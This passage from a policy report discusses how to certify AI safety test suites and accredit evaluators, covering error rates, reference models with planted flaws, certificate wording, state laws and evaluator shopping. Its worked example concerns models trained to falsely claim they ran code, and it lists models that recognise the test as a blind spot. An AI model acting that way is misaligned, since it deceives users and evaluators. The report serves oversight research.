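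METR publishes its data, so outsiders can also check the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses item response theory to estimate how difficult the 228 tasks are for AI. Difficulty mostly rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold. Evaluators who add longer tasks will have to re-estimate this relation.

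### Who maintains a suite

Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026). Only one regularly updated his benchmark. He assumes that AI developers will soon train on anything he publishes, so he estimates an "expiration date" for each dataset. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

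The researchers knew that benchmarks go out of date, but updating them takes time and money and brings little reward. One had meant to maintain his benchmark but never learned whether anyone was using it. Another, who works on mental health, found it hard to get new data. Those in industry said that their own safety evaluations use internal tests rather than published benchmarks, and that they keep adapting these tests, partly in response to user logs and feedback.

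A sample of five people, mostly from the researchers' own networks, can't show how common this is. Li and colleagues also find that the field has no established norms for when to revise or retire a benchmark. A certifier could partly address this by requiring a suite's makers to name a maintainer and a budget before certifying it.

The maintainer would also have to follow changes outside the models. One interviewee mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. A health misinformation suite that predates this advice could miss it in every model.

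### Cost and release schedules

METR estimates that the runs for one time-horizon evaluation should take about a day. Broken software, faulty tasks and checks for cheating stretch the whole process to at least one or two weeks. METR added six models to its tracker between 4 February and 8 May 2026, about one every two weeks, and in August it still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Revalidating a suite takes longer than these evaluations, which used an existing suite.

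Suppose a certifier needs three months to build 88 reference models and have a second laboratory measure them. If it started again with every new version, it would never finish, because versions arrive too quickly. In METR's log, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 all appear within about nine weeks. The pace had not slowed by late November, when thezvi was still catching up with OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon in the weekly newsletter *AI #196*.

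Reserving full revalidation for new base models makes the work more manageable. Certifiers can also share the cost of secret reference models and start building them as soon as a strong open-weight model comes out, since building and measuring them are the slow parts. Once the models are ready, running 500 requests on each of the 88 requires only 44,000 replies.

Evaluators often get little time before a release. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April. In a week, a certifier could spot-check the new version and run the suite on ten reference models it had built in advance. The full set would have to wait until after the release, so the first results on a new base model will usually come from a suite that the certifier has only partly revalidated.

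## Issuing, limiting and withdrawing a certificate

Readers of a suite's certificate need to know which models and settings its error rates come from, especially when the certifier has only partly revalidated the suite for a new base model. No agreed form for such a certificate exists. The following example is invented, for a suite that tests for false claims of having run code:

| Line | Example |
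|---|---|
| Suite | RunClaim 2.1, with checksums of the 500 requests, the harness, the grader and the scoring rule |
| Property | Claims to have run code when the model had no way to run any; no claim about intent or other kinds of deception |
| Models covered | Chat models without code tools, answering in English, on base models released before 1 March 2027 |
| Access required | 500 requests and the full replies; no access to weights |
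| Scoring rule | A person reads every flagged reply, and three confirmed false claims fail the model |
| Sensitivity | 45 of 46 flawed models flagged, so at least 90% for models that make false claims in 2% or more of replies |
| False alarms | 0 of 59 clean models flagged, so at most 5% for models at 0.1% or below |
| By training method | Documents 16 of 16, demonstrations 15 of 15, imitation of another model 14 of 15 |
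| Reference models | Built on two open-weight base models; a second laboratory confirmed each one |
| Ordinary models | One model with a natural flaw, flagged; no evidence yet that the error rates carry over |
| Known blind spots | Other languages, requests outside the named pool, rare triggers, models that recognise the test |
| Payment | The suite's maker paid a fixed fee in advance; the certifier sells it nothing else |
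| Validity | 1 March to 1 September 2027 |
| Suspended if | The grader or harness changes, items or reference models leak, or a spot check fails |

The suite caught 98% of the flawed models, but the certificate states 90% because that is the lower limit at 95% confidence. The limits for the three training methods taken separately are lower, at 83%, 82% and 72%, because each is based on only 15 or 16 models. A reader who thinks natural flaws most resemble those produced by the third method should rely on the 72%. All these limits assume that the cases are independent, which is doubtful because they share two base models.

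The certificate has an access line because developers often restrict what outsiders can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. If a developer allowed only 200 requests instead of 500, then with a perfect grader and the same scoring rule, the suite's chance of catching a model that makes false claims in 2% of its replies would fall from 99.7% to about 76%. An evaluator who worked under that restriction shouldn't cite the certificate.

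Two reporting formats can supply other fields. STREAM is a standard for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological evaluations, and Audit Cards record the context of an audit, such as who carried it out and with what access. Both describe an evaluation of a model, so a certifier would have to add the suite's error rates and reference cases.

Some of the evidence, including the secret reference models, has to stay confidential. For reports on AI systems, Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full record to the company and the oversight body, and publishing a statement of what the evaluation covered, its result and its limits. A certifier could split its evidence the same way, as long as it publishes the error rates and blind spots.

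### Wording that misleads

Suppose a developer runs RunClaim on its new chatbot, the chatbot passes, and the developer advertises it as "certified safe". Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Here the developer claims that the chatbot is safe in every respect. It tested one behaviour with 500 requests in English, and no evidence connects that result to how the chatbot handles requests for bomb instructions or help with cyberattacks. The certificate also belongs to the suite, so the chatbot itself is not certified.

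Less obvious wording can mislead too:

| Misleading | Supported by the evidence |
|---|---|
| "Certified safe" | "Version 3.2 passed RunClaim 2.1 on 4 April 2027, with one confirmed false claim in 500 replies" |
| "Detects 98% of dishonest models" | "Flagged 45 of 46 models trained to claim falsely that they had run code" |
| "Tested by an accredited evaluator" | "Tested by an evaluator accredited for prompt-based tests of chat models" |

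The third example matters because accreditation covers only named kinds of work. Kalkar and colleagues would require an organisation approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms to get separate approval before assessing hacking skills.

### Expiry, suspension and withdrawal

Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that testing an AI system once is not enough to verify it, because its answers vary with the version, the settings and chance. Likewise, testing a suite once is not enough to certify it permanently. Six months is a guess at a workable period for a certificate. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months, so even a six-month certificate would have to cover about three releases.

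A suspension gives the certifier time to find out what happened. One missed model shouldn't automatically lead to a suspension, because a suite with 90% sensitivity misses about one flawed model in ten. But the certifier should investigate every confirmed miss, since the model may have a kind of flaw that the reference models didn't include. If so, the certifier can add that kind of flaw to the blind spots or narrow the property. If the error rates no longer hold for the property on the certificate, the certifier has to withdraw the certificate.

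Withdrawal also affects models that have already passed. In the earlier example of 2,000 models, of which 5% were bad, a suite with 90% sensitivity would pass 1,815, including 10 bad ones. If its sensitivity were actually 60%, it would pass 1,845, including 40 bad ones, and nobody would know which ones were bad. The certifier therefore needs a public register of current, suspended and withdrawn certificates, and evaluators need a list of every report that relied on the suite so they can retest the models still in use.

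An evaluator can also lose its approval. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body review a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes evaluations and evaluations that drew credible complaints. The evaluator would have a deadline to correct minor problems, would have to pay for new analysis if its conclusions were unsupported, and would get no new assignments after serious or repeated failures. An Ohio bill introduced in December 2025 would also let the state revoke an evaluator's licence if its methods become obsolete.

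### Dividing the work

One possible division of the jobs looks like this:

| Job | Who could do it | Who should not |
|---|---|---|
| Build reference models | University groups or specialist firms | Makers of the suites under test |
| Confirm their properties | A second laboratory or a national measurement institute | The builders |
| Run proficiency tests | A provider that meets ISO/IEC 17043 | Evaluators who take the tests |
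| Accredit evaluators | A state agency or a non-profit accreditor | Anyone who sells evaluations |
| Certify suites | A certification body | Makers of the suites or the reference models |
| Decide what to do about a model | Developers, regulators and courts | The certifier |

If one body built the reference models and also certified suites for a fee, it would have to decide whether a suite that missed five models had failed or the models themselves were faulty. Either is possible, as with the six AuditBench models that failed a second laboratory's screening. But the body could lose a customer if it blamed the suite, and it would have to admit its own mistake if it blamed the models.

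Kalkar and colleagues divide responsibilities for similar reasons. Separate people would set the rules and apply them, nobody applying the rules would police themselves, and whoever paid would not control the result. Regulators and courts would use an evaluator's findings as evidence when deciding what to do. The scheme has no separate certifier of suites. The nearest equivalent is a "validation institution", such as NIST, that would study whether methods work and supply shared testing materials.

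Separating all these jobs will be difficult in a field this small. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the staff of leading AI companies and their contractors. If there aren't enough people, it is probably most important to keep those who hold the answer keys separate from those who take the tests.

Government bodies also have problems with independence. Two proposals in the US Congress would have the Commerce Department or its AI testing centre license evaluators. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the news agency that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.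 An accreditor in that position might find it hard to withdraw approval from an evaluator with political support.

### What existing schemes check

Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme comes closest to an accreditation scheme for AI evaluators. Singapore's minister for digital development announced it in May 2026, and the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of a government agency, planned to launch it by the third quarter. According to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the foundation will judge firms' technical competence against guidelines such as a government "starter kit", which covers five risks of language models, how to test for them and how to interpret the results. It will also check firms' standing, finances and capacity to do the work. Applicants pay no fee, so the foundation has one less reason to be lenient.

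The British Standards Institution (BSI) launched three assessments on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* explains that they cover high-risk biometric systems, finished applications built on language models, and how a company manages a product's risks. Only the assessment of language-model applications centres on performance tests, which can measure correctness, factual consistency and toxicity, among other things. A company that passes the risk-management assessment receives a certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust. A buyer who sees only the mark can't tell that the assessment covered risk management rather than the product's behaviour.

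AILuminate, from MLCommons, is a benchmark that grades chatbots on their replies to hazardous prompts. The schemes therefore assess different things:

| Scheme | What it assesses | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Tester Accreditation Programme | Testing firms | Competence against guidelines, standing and finances |
| BSI, biometric systems | A product and its maker's quality system | Technical documents and, where applicable, models and data sets |
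| BSI, language-model applications | A finished application | Performance tests |
| BSI, risk management | How a company manages one product's risks | Two published risk frameworks |
| AILuminate | A chatbot | Graded replies to prompts |

None of the published descriptions mentions a proficiency test on cases with known answers, and none of these schemes certifies a suite's error rates. The Singapore programme could add such a test most easily, because it already assesses testers. It could give each applicant several chatbots, some with planted weaknesses, and count the misses and false alarms. The co-founder of Vulcan, one of the firms interested in the programme, told The Straits Times that many testers may just run public data sets or generic prompts against a client's system. A firm that did only this would probably miss weaknesses that depend on the chatbot's own tools and data, and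 a review of the firm's written procedures might not reveal the problem.

### What the laws require

California passed two laws on AI evaluators in September 2026. The first, SB 813, sets up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", and the second, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. Illinois had already adopted SB 315, the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The EU AI Act deals with measurement methods directly, in Article 15(2), but only asks the European Commission to encourage their development. The entries on the state laws below follow the summary by Kalkar and colleagues:

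| Law | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Designated organisations must show expertise, independence and documented methods | Whether the methods work; no developer has to hire an evaluator |
| AB 1405 | AI auditors must register by 2029 | How accurate a registered auditor's findings are |
| SB 315 | Large frontier developers must have an annual audit of catastrophic risks from 2028, by competent and financially independent auditors | Who decides that an auditor is competent, and how |
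| EU AI Act, Article 15(2) | The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, working with bodies such as metrology authorities | What error rates a benchmark may have, and who checks them |

The word "documented" in SB 813 doesn't guarantee accuracy, since an evaluator could document every step of a suite that misses half of all flawed models. California can still ask for more, because an executive order requires a state agency to publish the application criteria by 1 May 2027, as Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports. Those criteria could require results from a proficiency test, or at least the known error rates of each suite an applicant intends to use.

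Connecticut's HB 5222 sets up a pilot with up to five approved evaluators, and companies whose systems the evaluators verify can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. If a favourable finding helps a company in court, the company has more reason to look for a lenient evaluator, and people harmed by the system have more reason to ask how often that evaluator is wrong.

### California's recommendations

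The September executive order also called for advice from state agencies and outside experts on stronger rules. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Governor Gavin Newsom presented it two days later. His four outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on AI alignment and regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists all four).

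The report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and license independent evaluators to check whether companies meet them. Evaluators would assess models throughout training and use, and give the state their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could revoke an evaluator's licence for a lack of independence or technical expertise, and would consider assigning evaluators to companies. The recommendations are not binding, and the legislature does not return until 7 December.

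The state would write the standards, but the licensed evaluators would turn them into testing procedures, so they would be running tests they had designed themselves. Coverage of the report mentions no outside check of whether those tests detect what they should. The state could add one by requiring each evaluator to run its procedure on a few reference models before using it on a real model.

The burden of proof would also shift to companies. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a commentary that strongly supports the plan, that a court could block further development of a model until the company proved it complied. A test that finds nothing would then count in the company's favour, so the test's sensitivity would matter even more than it does now.

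### Payment and evaluator shopping

Developers usually choose and pay their own evaluators, or invite them in. According to CalMatters, a METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that evaluators face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the state legislator behind AB 1405 has heard evaluators say they must be careful because they want to be let back in.

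Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. This gave agencies a reason to rate generously, and investors relied on ratings that didn't reflect the risk.

A developer that shops for an evaluator can get a false pass even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a flawed model goes to five evaluators, each of whom has a 90% chance of catching the flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A developer that published only the favourable report would appear to have passed a test with 90% sensitivity. Makers of suites could shop among certifiers in the same way. Requiring everyone to register evaluations before they start and publish every result would prevent this.

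Several proposals would also take the choice of evaluator away from the company. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay a compulsory fee into a pooled fund, and that a separately governed administrator select and pay the evaluators. Companies could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of skill, but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. They could not sell advice or repairs to companies they evaluate.

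A pooled fund would still leave some conflicts of interest. An evaluator that depends on the fund might try to please its administrator, and one that hopes to work for an AI company later still has a reason to be lenient. A company can also influence the result by withholding information. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a proper finding, so that a company can't pass by doing so.

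### Whether to accredit evaluators now

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues for starting early. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators against minimum standards, help new firms enter the market, and assign evaluators to audits. Companies would pay an opt-in fee. It mainly argues that safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by firms they have chosen, which nobody would accept for cars, toys or medicines.

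Waiting is also risky because the market is already growing. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in its AI assurance market in 2024, though independent third-party firms were a fairly small part of it (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025)). If rules on independence come only after the methods mature, companies and evaluators may by then have built their businesses around the present arrangement and resist changing it.

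On the other hand, official approval could make weak tests look reliable. Kalkar and colleagues warn that findings from methods without evidence of validity can influence the decisions of companies and policymakers. A certificate could give such findings influence more easily than an ordinary report, since many people will read only the certificate's title. Early rules can also be hard to change. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), acting too soon on AI policy generally risks entrenching ineffective policies, while delay could leave serious risks unaddressed.

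Legal requirements may lower the quality of the work too. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues wrote guidelines for policymakers. They concluded that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when an assessment serves only to satisfy a law, Jefferson Public Radio reports. If the law requires an accredited evaluator but not a test with known error rates, many companies will probably hire the cheapest accredited evaluator.

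Treating independence and validity separately would resolve much of this dispute. The parts of the Federation's proposal that ban evaluators from owning shares in the companies they evaluate, and have a third party assign the work, could start now, before any suite is validated. The proposal's opt-in fee is a weakness, though, because the companies with the most to hide could stay out. A certificate for a suite, however, has no value without measured error rates.

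Kalkar and colleagues propose a staged approach. At first, an oversight body would approve evaluators based on what it can already verify, namely their technical expertise, knowledge of the field and quality management. Evaluators would have to use validated methods as these appear. Until then, they would have to disclose when no sufficiently reliable method exists for the question they were asked.

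The proposal doesn't specify how much evidence makes a method "validated", or who would declare that the next stage had begun. Without a date or a numerical test, the first stage could last indefinitely. A regulator could avoid this by certifying suites only for a few narrow properties and setting the required evidence in advance, for example no misses on 29 independent flawed models and no false alarms on 59 clean ones.

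Proficiency tests of evaluators could also start before anyone knows what a reasonable pass mark is. Wiblin notes that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every major AI company in depth, so a strict pass mark might leave too few to do the work. For the first year or two, evaluators could be required to take the tests but not to pass them. The organiser would publish the overall error rates and tell each evaluator its own. The regulator could then set a pass mark based on those results and on how many misses the public can accept.
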